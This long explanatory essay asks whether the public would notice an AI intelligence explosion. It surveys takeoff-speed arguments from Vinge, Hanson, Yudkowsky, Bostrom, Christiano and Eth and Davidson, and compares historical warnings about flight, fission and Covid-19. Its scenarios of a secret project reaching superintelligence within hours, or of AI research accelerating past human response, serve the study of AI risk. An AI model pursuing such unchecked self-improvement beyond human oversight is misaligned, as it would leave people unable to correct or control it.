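If Hanson was right, outsiders would see many companies advancing together and selling steadily better systems, with investment rising and prices falling, and could learn what was happening from the market. If Yudkowsky was right, the decisive project might look like any other research project until near the end, and even someone who followed the market closely might learn nothing from it. But Hanson also expected the economy to double in weeks or months, so the public would see the change clearly but have little time to respond.

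### An event people might miss

The year before that debate, Vinge returned to the signs he had listed in 1993. He asked what people would see if no Singularity came. Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, still considered the Singularity the most likely outcome apart from a catastrophe, but expanded on the argument he had added in 2003, that software might never catch up with hardware. He described the failure as a chain of events:

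- Large software projects fail more and more spectacularly, until no amount of money can disguise it.
- Fully automatic systems cause disasters that human operators would not. Air traffic controllers occasionally let two aircraft collide, but a software bug could bring a dozen to the same point.
- Customers stop buying more advanced computers because nobody can use them properly.
- Chipmakers slow down, and Moore's law ends even though no physical limit has stopped it.

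Vinge called the result the "Age of Failed Dreams". It would have excellent entertainment and enormous databases, but no software able to exploit them. Most people would not be surprised. He joked that in 2040 elderly enthusiasts would wander their retirement homes asking where the Singularity was.

These signs are more useful than the ones from 1993, because a successful Singularity would not produce most of them. They would still take years to interpret, because some large software projects have always failed, and an outsider would have to show that the failures were getting worse.

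In his 2008 essay on the signs of the Singularity, Vinge thought that what people noticed would depend on the route to superhuman intelligence. He kept the four routes from 1993 and added a fifth, "Digital Gaia", in which tiny processors embedded in everyday objects form a network with superhuman abilities. This route would be hard to deny because the ordinary world would behave so strangely. The internet route, in which people and their networks together become superhuman, would leave the most room for argument, because there might be no machine to point to and people would be part of what they were trying to detect.

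Vinge was answering Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, who had suggested that the Singularity might happen without anyone noticing. Brooks expected it to be a period instead of an event. Machines would become a little more intelligent with each generation, and people would add some of the same technology to their own bodies, so there would be no clear moment when machines overtook them. But he proposed milestones that an ordinary parent could check. A machine with general intelligence would need to recognise objects as well as a two-year-old, use language as well as a four-year-old, handle things as well as a six-year-old and understand people as well as an eight-year-old. He thought this might take 10 years or 100.

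Brooks also wondered whether some form of general intelligence already existed on Google's servers. At a conference in 2007 he asked Peter Norvig, a senior scientist there, whether Google had noticed anything unexpected in its network. Norvig said it had not. An outsider had no way to check his answer.

The same 2008 essay also describes the opposite case, in which a research group is trying out variations on its general theory when one experiment finally works, and the result transforms the world within hours. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quotes this passage and presents it as what Vinge thought would probably happen, but in the passage Vinge discussed only the "possibility" of a hard takeoff. He based it partly on Slammer, a computer worm that infected most of the vulnerable machines on the internet in about ten minutes in 2003. Slammer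 is good evidence that software can spread faster than people can react, but not that it can become more intelligent that quickly, because every copy of the worm was the same.

Vinge (2010) thought people still knew no more than before about life after the Singularity, but suggested they might be learning more about the years leading up to it. He said that watching the field from year to year felt like watching an avalanche. He had once thought the best comparison for the Singularity was the rise of humans among other animals, but he now preferred the Cambrian explosion, about half a billion years ago, when many new kinds of animal appeared over millions of years. In that comparison, many new kinds of mind would arrive together from different directions, and an outsider who watched only one field would miss most of them.

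Vinge's best-known remark about noticing the Singularity comes from a video interview the next year. According to The Kurzweil Library's *When the Singularity happens, it will be ‘very obvious’* (2011), he gave three answers when asked how people would know. Things might happen that no human could explain. People might say that the Singularity had happened and then prove better than you at everything. Or 2070 might arrive without a Singularity, and believers would still be around to say, "It happened and you never noticed it!"

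Vinge meant that line as a joke about people who would never admit they had been wrong, though on its own it sounds like a warning that the Singularity could pass unseen. He said in the same interview that the real event would be so spectacular that nobody would question it. *Excerpts from The Spike* records a remark he made years earlier, in which he imagined someone looking west shortly after the Singularity and not remembering a mountain range being there.

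Vinge's joke that the Singularity has already happened, but too subtly for most people to see, can't be tested, and someone could make the same claim in any year. His other two answers can be tested, but only once machines or enhanced people are already superhuman, so testing them would confirm the Singularity without giving any warning of it. His 2008 view is also hard to reconcile with the interview, because if a superhuman internet would leave room for argument, at least one kind of Singularity would not be obvious.

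### Bostrom's three speeds

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) replaced the soft and hard takeoffs with three speeds:

- A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries. Governments have time to debate, try different policies and build new institutions.
- A moderate takeoff lasts months or years. People can respond, but have little time to test their ideas or negotiate with one another.
- A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days. People have almost no opportunity to think about what to do.

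He claimed that in the fast case, people might not notice anything unusual before the outcome was settled. They wouldn't have time to respond, so the result would depend on preparations they had already made.

Even a moderate takeoff could be too fast for ordinary politics, since a law that takes three years to pass and enforce might come too late. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff was less likely than a moderate or fast one.

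He explained the speeds with a simple relation:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. While people do most of the work, the effort grows only as fast as they can hire staff and buy equipment. Once the system does most of the work, every improvement also adds to the effort. Intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant, faster than exponentially if it falls, and linearly if it rises in step with the effort.

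This fills the gap in Good's argument, since Good did not specify the size of each improvement. It does not give the size of recalcitrance or the direction in which it will move. Nobody in 2014 could measure it, so Bostrom could not calculate whether a takeoff would take hours or years. He did give reasons for thinking recalcitrance might be low around human level. For example, a system that had learned to read well could quickly absorb everything people had written.

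Bostrom also distinguished how fast the takeoff happens from how long it takes to start. AI might take a century to reach human level and then go far beyond it in a day. People who had watched it improve slowly all their lives would expect that to continue, so their experience would make them less prepared.

### Christiano's test

In 2018 Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, proposed judging the speed of takeoff by world output instead of intelligence. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. If the one-year doubling comes first, takeoff is fast.

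Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19 percent a year, compared with roughly 3 percent in recent decades. At that rate, building, hiring, firing and invention would happen far faster than anyone alive had experienced. If Christiano was right that such growth would come first, the public would see an upheaval before the most extreme changes began.

He expected it because somebody usually builds a slightly worse version before the best one. Before an AI that could double world output in a year, there would be less capable but still extremely valuable AIs, which companies would already be using to make money. The usual objection is again that human abilities seem to have jumped far beyond those of other apes. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting for the ability to build a civilisation, so an easy improvement went unused for a long time, but AI companies look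 for every useful improvement. This is a good reason to expect few large jumps, although companies can also overlook things.

"Slow" can be misleading, because a slow takeoff need not happen later than a fast one. In a slow takeoff, AI changes the economy a great deal before it becomes superhuman, so at any date before then the world would look stranger than it would before a fast takeoff.

Suppose each doubling of output takes half as long as the last, as in the example of faster-than-exponential growth. A two-year doubling would follow the four-year one, and then a one-year doubling. Someone who waited for the four-year doubling to finish would have two years of warning before the one-year doubling began, and four years before the formula stopped giving a finite answer. Someone who reacted halfway through the four-year doubling would have two more years in each case.

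Hanson's 2008 scenario shows how small the difference between a slow and a fast takeoff can be. In it, output starts doubling annually within three years of the first clear departure from normal. Suppose output grows by 5 percent in the last normal year. If it grows by 10, 25 and 45 percent in the next three years, it more than doubles over the four years, and the takeoff counts as slow. If it grows by 6, 12 and 40 percent instead, it rises by only about 75 percent before the first one-year doubling, and the takeoff counts as fast. People in either case would have almost the same experience and the same few years in which to act.

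The test also works only if AI raises output before it does anything more drastic. If a company used its best system only for its own research, even a very capable system would add little to world output at first. Even if output grew 19 percent a year, people could not tell from that alone what was causing it. Many would probably see it as an extraordinary boom. Yudkowsky had argued the year before that no event would serve as a public fire alarm for AI.

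## 2017 to 2021: the argument that there will be no public alarm

In a slow takeoff, people would see years of upheaval but might still not react. In 2017 Yudkowsky argued that there is no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. He was writing mainly against researchers who wanted to delay safety work until AGI was clearly close, and he thought nobody would ever get a sign that clear. If he was right about researchers, the public is in a worse position, because much of what it knows about AI comes from them.

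His argument has four steps:

1. People who see an ambiguous danger in company tend to hold back, because they don't want to look frightened and everyone else seems calm.
2. A fire alarm gets them moving by creating common knowledge. Everyone knows it is time to leave, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.
3. Every sign of approaching AGI, short of AGI itself, will be open to dispute.
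4. So no sign will make it acceptable for everyone to react together, and people who wait for one will act too late or not at all.

The second step is unusual because most people assume that a fire alarm works by providing evidence of a fire. Yudkowsky pointed out that people leave a building for an alarm but hesitate when they see smoke coming from under a door, even though the smoke is stronger evidence of fire. He couldn't remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a real fire.

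### The smoke-filled room

The first step in the argument comes from an experiment in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Latane and Darley, 1968). The researchers asked students to fill in questionnaires in a waiting room, then let smoke in through a wall vent to see who would report it.

| People in the room | How many reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 75% of students |
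| Three students who knew nothing about the smoke | 38% of groups (3 of 8) |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10% of students |

If each student in a group of three had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, at least one would have reported it in more than 98 percent of groups ($1 - 0.25^3$). Only one of the 24 students in these groups reported it in the first four minutes.

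Yudkowsky thought the students stayed put because they feared looking foolish, and that people in this position mistake their embarrassment for uncertainty about the danger. But the students who hadn't reported the smoke said they had decided it wasn't from a fire. Many took it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suspected a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Latané and Darley preferred the explanation that each student saw the others sitting calmly and concluded that nothing was wrong.

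In an earlier experiment that supports them, participants heard someone in another room having what sounded like a seizure. According to a psychology textbook from Macmillan, only 31 percent of those who believed four other people were listening tried to help before the seizure ended. Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, pointed out in a reply to Yudkowsky that these listeners couldn't see one another, so embarrassment probably isn't the whole explanation.

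The two explanations suggest different remedies. If people are embarrassed to react, they need permission. If they are taking other people's calm as evidence of safety, they need to know that the others are privately worried too, which they could learn from an opinion poll.

The experiment used only eight groups of three, and some students guessed that the smoke was part of a study. Fischer and colleagues (2011) reviewed later research and found that bystanders make less difference when an emergency is clearly dangerous. So the experiment shows that a group can sit through a warning that most people would report if they were alone, but it is much weaker evidence of how often this happens when the danger is real.

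### Why every sign would be arguable

Yudkowsky's main reason for the third step was that an impressive result can show either that AI has become more capable or that the task was easier than people thought. Some people had believed a computer would need something like general intelligence to become world chess champion, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov with methods that worked for little besides chess. Yudkowsky took AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a leading Go player in 2016, more seriously because its methods were more general. But he didn't know whether it meant AGI was ten years away, and he thought nobody else did either.

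He also thought experts would be bad at warning the public, because they judge how far away AGI is by how hard their own work feels. Research at the frontier always feels hard, even when next year's tools will make this year's problems easy. A breakthrough also depends on what the best-informed team knows, and most experts are not on that team.

At one conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of leading researchers, who had mostly agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered, and one of their examples was unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything. Yudkowsky concluded that people who can't say what is impossible in two years have no basis for confidence about what is impossible in ten.

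Grace's survey of 352 researchers added evidence for this argument. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years, but when researchers were asked about every occupation, the figure was 121 years. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the answers should have been close. The order of the questions may explain part of the gap, because the occupations group first gave dates for several particular jobs and may have felt they had to put "all occupations" later than any of them. Even so, the public can't learn much about when to worry from a forecast that changes by 77 years with the wording.

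Even sensible forecasts can fail to give warning. If AGI depends on a single insight, and each year there is a 5 percent chance that someone has it, the expected wait is always twenty years, even just before the insight arrives. A perfect forecaster would give the same estimate every year, and outsiders could not tell from it that AGI was close. If AGI depends on many small improvements instead, as Kurzweil supposed, the predicted wait should shorten as the date approaches. The third step is therefore much stronger if progress comes in rare jumps.

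Yudkowsky allowed that the signs might become blatant shortly before the end. He imagined a flood of alarming research papers, after which even some sceptics might say that AGI was only fifteen years away. Others would still object that no AI was writing computer science papers or holding a truly sensible conversation. He didn't expect institutions to suddenly improve at that point, because a society competent enough to respond well to the last warning would have responded to earlier ones.

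Most of this argument is reasoning about people and institutions. Yudkowsky relied on the history of flight and nuclear energy for evidence that new technologies arrive with little warning. He claimed that important developments very often still seem decades away five years before they happen, even to scientists close to the work.

### Powered flight, 1903 to 1908

Wilbur and Orville Wright made the first powered flights in a heavier-than-air machine at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, on 17 December 1903. The longest covered 852 feet. Most of the public did not believe them for more than four years.

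Fred Kelly's *They Wouldn't Believe The Wrights Had Flown* (1955) gives the fullest account of that disbelief. The date comes from a reprint and looks wrong, because Kelly quotes Orville Wright from a recent conversation and Orville died in 1948. Kelly was the brothers' authorised biographer, so he had a motive to blame the newspapers, but he admitted that he had dismissed the story himself as a young reporter.

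In 1904 the Wright brothers began flying over a cow pasture eight miles from Dayton, Ohio, beside a road and a passenger railway. They invited the newspapers to their first attempt. A dozen or more reporters came, but the engine ran badly, the wind dropped, and the machine flew only about sixty feet. One or two returned the next day, and none came after that. On 5 October 1905 Wilbur flew 24 miles in 38 minutes while a farmer named Amos Stauffer kept ploughing in the next field.

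Dan Kumler, who had been city editor of a Dayton newspaper, told Kelly that railway passengers used to come to his office and ask why the paper had printed nothing about the flights. He found them a nuisance. "We just didn't believe it," he said. Important scientists had argued in print that such flight was impossible. The astronomer Simon Newcomb did so less than two months before Kitty Hawk.

*Scientific American* also doubted the story in early 1906. Its article, quoted in Historic Wings' *The Wright Aeroplane and its Fabled Performance* (2016), argued that American reporters, who would climb down the chimney of a fifteen-storey building to get a story, would have found this one long ago. Kelly thought many of the passengers had reasoned the same way, assuming that a real flying machine would have been in the newspapers. But the local editors were silent only because they didn't believe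 the passengers. This resembles the smoke-filled room, except that it lasted for years and involved people who never met.

Anyone who made the effort could find out in about a day that the Wrights had flown. In December 1905 a member of the French Aero Club cabled relatives in Ohio to ask for an investigation. His brother-in-law, Henry Weaver, who had never heard of the Wrights, went to Dayton and spoke to Orville, a banker's family and several neighbours. Weaver went home convinced, but nearly all the club's members still doubted the flights after his report reached Paris.

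A. I. Root, who sold beekeeping supplies, saw the Wright brothers fly their first full circle in September 1904 and wrote about it in his magazine, *Gleanings in Bee Culture*. He sent an eyewitness account to *Scientific American*, which didn't use it. The US War Department had more reason than most to check, but in October 1905, the month the brothers flew 24 miles, an army board answered their offer by saying it would not consider a flying machine until one had reached the stage of "practical operation".

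The brothers may have been partly to blame, though Kelly insisted that they were not secretive. East Carolina University states that they deliberately avoided the press in 1904 and 1905 for fear that reporters would discover how they controlled the machine, and a later Scientific American article gives a similar explanation. The two accounts are partly compatible. The brothers were hardly hiding the machine when they flew it over an open field beside a railway, although they did ask one visitor not to take photographs. But after October 1905 they stopped flying until 1908, according to American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe to Fly*. During that time they refused to show the aircraft to anyone who had not signed a contract, according to National Air and Space Museum text reproduced by Science 2.0. So the evidence became harder to check just as more people began asking about it.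 A New York Herald commentary of February 1906 concluded that the brothers were "either fliers or liars".

The magazine came to accept the Wrights' claims in stages. In April 1906 Scientific American's *The Wright Aeroplane and Its Performances* printed the brothers' statement that they had made 160 flights averaging a mile each. In May 1908 reporters from New York, Washington, Chicago and London went to the North Carolina coast and watched new trials. The magazine wrote that there could be "no further doubt", according to a chronology by the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. That summer thousands of people watched Wilbur fly in France. Air & Space Magazine's *I Have Today Seen Wilbur Wright and his Great White Bird* counts these among the brothers' first official public flights.

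The lag ended because the Wrights had contracts with the US government and a group of French financiers, and to fulfil them and get paid, they had to show that the machine worked.

Yudkowsky's use of this history is roughly right, but his account of Wilbur Wright needs qualifying. He wrote that in 1901 Wilbur told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. The story comes from a speech Wilbur gave in Paris on 5 November 1908, reproduced by Aviation Quotations, in which he told it as an example of his own bad judgment. Orville remembered the figure as a thousand years. Wilbur was probably discouraged in 1901, but a story told seven years later is poor evidence that he made a considered forecast.

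Yudkowsky also claimed that, because knowledge spread slowly, respected intellectuals still thought heavier-than-air flight impossible four years after the Wrights flew. But news of Kitty Hawk quickly reached the Associated Press's man in Dayton, who rejected the story. By late 1907, informed skeptics mostly doubted the Wrights' claims and no longer doubted that flight was possible. In *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright*, Chanute pointed Wilbur to remarks by Ernest Archdeacon of the Aero Club de France, who increasingly doubted that the brothers had flown first. Archdeacon was speaking after a flight by the aviator Henri Farman, so he can hardly have thought flight impossible.

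Specialists had reason to expect flight earlier still. Chanute, an engineer and friend of the Wrights, published scale drawings of their 1902 glider in a French journal in August 1903, according to Dayton History Books. East Carolina University describes informed observers between 1903 and 1908 as expecting powered flight almost any day. They were following the right technology but did not realize that it had already arrived.

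### Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1945

The public was unaware of developments in nuclear energy because a government worked hard to keep them secret. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus in December 1938, and the news reached American physicists in January 1939. The physicists did not yet know whether each split released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction.

Yudkowsky wrote that in 1939 Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. The figure seems to come from the physicist Leo Szilard, whose recollection Richard Rhodes quotes in *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986). In Szilard's account, Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons and might allow a chain reaction. When their colleague Isidor Rabi asked what "remote" meant, Fermi said ten percent. Yudkowsky's number is fair, but Fermi was making a first guess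 about an experiment that nobody had finished. Within weeks he and Szilard had both found evidence of the neutrons, and in March 1939 Fermi went to Washington to brief the US Navy. He ran the first reactor on 2 December 1942.

Yudkowsky also believed that Fermi said in 1940 that nuclear power was fifty years away, but he admitted that he had lost the source. He also wrote that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed energy from fission as "moonshine" in a 1933 speech. Rutherford was talking about energy from atomic reactions in general, since fission was not discovered until 1938. The example still supports Yudkowsky's argument, because one of the world's leading experts and a less famous physicist drew opposite conclusions from the same knowledge. Szilard read a report of Rutherford's speech, disagreed with it and soon thought of the chain reaction.

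The public could follow fission research at first. Newspapers reported the discovery of fission, and in May 1940 the *New York Times* ran a front-page article on uranium as a vast source of power. By then American physicists had begun to withhold their results, and the government later took over the research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that prominent American scientists had stopped publishing on fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. Flerov could tell because he knew who ought to have been publishing. An ordinary newspaper reader would have had to notice that articles had stopped appearing on a subject they barely understood.

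At its height the project employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were making. The public learned of the bomb when President Truman announced it after the attack on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. German physicists whom the British were holding in a country house heard the news on the radio that evening. Several had worked on nuclear energy during the war, and Werner Heisenberg, the most famous of them, at first refused to believe it.

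Yudkowsky was right about the public. Voters could do nothing about the bomb in the two years and eight months between the first reactor and Hiroshima because they didn't know about it. But his argument fits the insiders less well. Szilard began pressing other physicists to keep their results secret in early 1939, when a chain reaction was still only a possibility, and that summer he helped write the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about uranium bombs. They acted without an alarm, on uncertain evidence, because they understood that evidence and feared that Germany would build a bomb first.

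### Covid-19, January to March 2020

Covid-19 came after Yudkowsky's essay, so he can't have chosen it to fit his argument. The essential facts about it were also public within weeks, unlike those about flight and the atomic bomb.

On 31 December 2019 the World Health Organization (WHO) learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, a Chinese city of about 11 million people. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new virus on 11 January 2020. On 20 January Zhong Nanshan, a doctor leading a government team, confirmed that the virus spread from person to person, and three days later the authorities sealed off the city. On 30 January the WHO declared an international public health emergency, then its highest level of alert.

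That declaration was about as close to a fire alarm as the world had. Governments had agreed on the procedure years earlier for this purpose, and the announcement was front-page news. Yet for another five or six weeks, most governments in Europe and the Americas did little beyond restricting travel. On 25 February, Nancy Messonnier of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention warned that disruption to everyday life might be severe, and many people still thought this was alarmist.

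Public behaviour changed within a few days in March. Italy locked down the whole country on 9 March. On 11 March the WHO called the outbreak a pandemic, a term with less legal force than its January declaration. That evening America's National Basketball Association suspended its season. Britain told people to stay at home on 23 March. By then people could see hospitals overflowing in Italy and their own neighbours cancelling plans.

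Doctors in Wuhan knew about the virus by late December, and by the last week of January any government or newspaper reader could have known that it spread between people and was serious enough to close a huge city. Common knowledge lagged by about seven more weeks, until people saw others like them reacting, as one would expect from the smoke experiment. It came in time to prevent many deaths, but too late to contain the virus.

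Taiwan responded much sooner. It began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December, before anyone had confirmed that the virus spread between people. After an outbreak of SARS, a related disease, in 2003, Taiwan had built a system for handling the next outbreak. Its officials had no better proof than anyone else, but they had already decided how to act on weak evidence.

### How people misjudge exponential growth

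The delay elsewhere may have come partly from how people think about growth. In mid-February 2020, the United States had 15 confirmed cases. Fifteen cases that double every three days become about 15,000 in a month, but someone who expects another handful each week will see no reason to cancel anything.

Psychologists had studied this error long before the pandemic. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, gave people series of numbers such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 and asked them to continue the trend. Each of these numbers is about 2.7 times the one before, so the number five steps after 148 is roughly 22,000. It was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct figure. The error was larger when the series rose faster. Neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience of growth improved the answers.

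Research during the pandemic was more encouraging. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three studies run in the United States at the end of March 2020. Participants tended to assume that the virus spread by the same amount each day. Warning them about this mistake raised both their estimates and their support for social distancing. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result, since a higher estimate can still be far too low.

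Another remedy is to present the growth differently. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sela (2020) described to participants a country with 974 cases. If cases grow by 26 percent a day, there are about a million after 30 days, but if restrictions cut the growth to 9 percent a day, there are only about 13,000. Most participants drastically underestimated how many cases the restrictions would prevent. They did better when the researchers gave doubling times of three days and eight days instead of percentages. They did best when asked how much time the restrictions would gain before the country reached a million cases. The median participant correctly answered about 50 days.

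That finding is useful here because the question is whether people would notice in time. People may be unable to picture something a thousand times larger, but they can understand that they have three years to pass a law that takes four. However, the experiments gave participants a reliable growth rate, which made the task easier than it would be in life. In February 2020, people first had to find the figures and believe them, and too little testing made the early counts misleading. The experiments also used constant growth rates. If doubling times are shrinking, even someone who correctly extrapolates from the past rate will underestimate future growth.

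Misjudging growth can't explain everything, either. Governments had epidemiologists who could do the arithmetic, and many of them still waited.

### Grace's reply: people act without alarms

Grace agreed with about half of Yudkowsky's essay but thought he had misunderstood how people respond to danger. In her view, they rarely wait for a single decisive event. One person mentions an odd smell, another agrees and goes to look, and concern rises or falls as people compare impressions. A few brave people accept the embarrassment of raising the problem early, which makes it easier for others to follow.

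Grace began with literal fire alarms, which people often ignore. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, participants sitting with actors stayed in the room while an alarm rang. A 1979 fire at a Woolworths shop in Manchester killed ten people, all of them in the restaurant, and some witnesses said diners had wanted to finish their meals. She was unsure how well the evidence supported that explanation. In another filmed test, people waited for instructions when they heard an alarm, but moved quickly when a person in a high-visibility vest told them to leave. If alarms don't reliably create common knowledge even for fires, the lack of one for AI matters less than Yudkowsky thought.

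According to Grace, fire alarms help in several more ordinary ways. They wake people who are asleep, and their noise is so unpleasant that people want to leave anyway. They also give people an excuse to act, because someone who looks for a fire after an alarm seems more reasonable than someone who does so because of a faint smell. Most of these effects come in degrees, and much of the evidence about AI can work in the same way. A person who might feel silly saying that AI seems dangerous can cite Grace's finding that the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at about 5 percent.

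Grace then listed dangers that people took seriously without any obvious alarm. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences found strong evidence that industrial gases were destroying the ozone layer, and several countries then banned some uses of them. Biologists worried about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on safety rules, although some colleagues objected until the end. Concern about climate change also grew gradually. She doubted that even Hiroshima worked as an alarm, because Japan had not surrendered when the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later.

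Asilomar and the early ozone bans are good evidence against the claim that people can't act on disputed signs, since in both cases people acted before the danger had caused any obvious disaster. But few people had to cooperate, because a small community of biologists ran the experiments and a handful of chemical companies made most of the gases. Governments didn't agree on a worldwide ozone treaty until 1987, two years after scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. Climate change requires millions of people and competing governments to change course, and concern about it has grown for decades without enough action to stop the warming.

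A reader made a similar objection in the discussion of Grace's essay, *Beyond fire alarms*. The reader argued that most dangers may have no fire alarm and that people may handle them badly as a result, citing Covid-19, the Chernobyl reactor, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and global warming. Grace had counted Covid-19 as evidence for her view, because many people were cautious without any single alarm. She showed that people can recognise a danger without an alarm, and her critic showed that even then they often fail to act effectively in time.

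Grace partly conceded this. She wrote that the usual process of gathering evidence and comparing impressions doesn't look obviously adequate, and in a footnote she suspected that with AI it would lead people to act together too late. Her main practical difference from Yudkowsky was her view that people can build alarms. Someone had to invent smoke detectors, and an office manager can write an evacuation rule before there is any fire without looking frightened. She suggested choosing measurable thresholds for AI in advance, getting respected institutions to agree on what should happen at each, and publishing how close the technology is to them. Among these cases, Taiwan's preparations after SARS best support that idea, although the WHO's declaration in January 2020 shows that an alarm built in advance can still fail if nobody is required to act on it.

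### How far the precedents apply

Flight and fission are poor evidence that new technologies usually surprise people, because both are famous partly for having done so. Other technologies arrived with plenty of notice. In 1961, President Kennedy announced the goal of landing on the Moon, eight years before it happened, and the public followed the attempts on television. Others, such as nuclear fusion power stations, have seemed a few decades away for most of a century and have still not arrived. To find out how often technologies come as a surprise, a historian would need a list that was compiled for another purpose and included the failures.

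This objection defeats Yudkowsky's claim that such surprises happen "very often", because two examples can't establish how often anything happens. It weakens his practical advice less. Someone deciding whether to wait for a clear sign only needs to know that a technology can arrive without one, as flight and fission did.

Fission is the closest match for a short takeoff inside one secret project, but it is a poor match for one that lasts about a decade and involves rival companies, which would have to show customers what their systems can do in order to sell them. Covid-19 had the right sort of growth and a deadline for acting, but the whole episode lasted weeks, which left no time to pass ordinary laws or wait for an election.

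Flight is the best match overall. The Wrights improved their machine in small steps over several years, did much of the work where anyone could watch, and eventually had to demonstrate it to sell it. People failed to notice mainly because they trusted experts who had called flight impossible and newspapers that didn't mention it. In a slow takeoff, the evidence could likewise be in plain view while most people wait for somebody else to take it seriously.

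If the public took as long to accept such a change as it took to accept the Wrights' flight, general belief would come about four and a half years after the first real success. In a ten-year takeoff, that would leave about five and a half years, enough time for a country that needed three years to pass and enforce a law. In a four-year takeoff, general belief would come about six months after the takeoff had ended.

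Even the ten-year figure is probably generous. The harm from ignoring the Wrights hardly grew over time, because the aircraft of 1908 was still a fragile machine that could carry two people. A technology that doubled in capability every year would be more than twenty times as capable by the time the public believed in it, and a law that suited the first version might be of little use against the later one.

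## 2021 to 2026: whether AI research can speed itself up

Whether the public has ten years or four depends largely on how fast AI improves once AI systems do the research. Bostrom's answer in 2014 depended on how hard the next improvement is to find, which nobody could measure at the time. By the early 2020s, researchers had about ten years of records of how quickly AI programs had improved and how many people had worked on them. They began using these records to estimate whether automated AI research, done by AI systems instead of people, would keep getting faster.

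Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out the calculation that later researchers have mostly built on in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They asked whether better software alone could produce an intelligence explosion if the number of computer chips stayed fixed. By software they meant everything except the chips, including a neural network's design, how it learns and the data it learns from. Sceptics had often objected that machines could not produce better chips quickly enough, but that objection would not apply to a software intelligence explosion because it would not require new factories.

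### The loop with the hardware fixed

When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Those researchers find the next improvement sooner, unless it is so much harder to find that doubling their number doesn't make up for the difficulty.

Eth and Davidson illustrated this with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, two researchers need three months for the six, and four researchers need four and a half months for the 18. Each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the number of researchers keeps growing.

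If the second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If the number of papers rises by half each time, every doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months.

The returns to research, $r$, separate these cases. They are the number of times software doubles in efficiency when cumulative research doubles once. The formula for the doubling times takes three steps:

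1. For software to double once, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$. Each doubling therefore needs $2^{1/r}$ times as much new research as the last.
2. Each doubling also leaves twice as many AI researchers running on the same chips.
3. The time for each doubling therefore changes by a factor of $2^{1/r}/2$, or $2^{1/r-1}$.

If $r$ is 1, the factor is 1 and growth is exponential. If $r$ is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. The calculation assumes that AI does all the research and that twice as many researchers get twice as much done, with no duplicated effort. The table also assumes that the first doubling takes six months, roughly the pace at which Eth and Davidson thought AI software was improving while people did the research.

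| $r$ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to become about 1,000 times as efficient | Time until the formula has no finite answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 135% | 27 years | never |
| 1 | 100% | 5 years | never |
| 1.07 | 96% | 4.1 years | 11.3 years |
| 1.4 | 82% | 2.4 years | 2.8 years |
| 2 | 71% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |

Software can't really become infinitely efficient, so the last column only shows when the model must have stopped describing the world.

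If $r$ is 2, a country that needs three years to pass and enforce a law would be more than a year late even if it started on the first day. If $r$ is 1.07, the country would have plenty of time but would find it hard to notice anything unusual. After two years, software would have doubled 4.3 times instead of the 4 times expected under plain exponential growth, and nobody can measure AI software that precisely.

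The formula also implies that, for any $r$ above 1, the pace of progress doubles exactly halfway to the limit and reaches ten times its starting level after nine-tenths of the time. A cautious observer who waits for the pace to double would have ten months left if $r$ is 2, and between five and six years if it is 1.07.

### Why the starting speed matters as much as r

Eth and Davidson thought the first doubling after full automation would probably take less than six months, because the research workforce would suddenly be much larger. Training a leading AI model takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained a model in 2025 could probably then run hundreds of thousands of copies. They expected that number to reach many millions within a few years.

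They allowed that the copies might be inefficient at first. If an AI needs thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand people. But they expected the computing time needed to fall quickly, and their rough estimate was that software might then double every month or two.

If the first doubling takes one month, all the times in the table shrink to a sixth of their length. The model then reaches its limit in under four months if $r$ is 2, and in less than two years if $r$ is 1.07.

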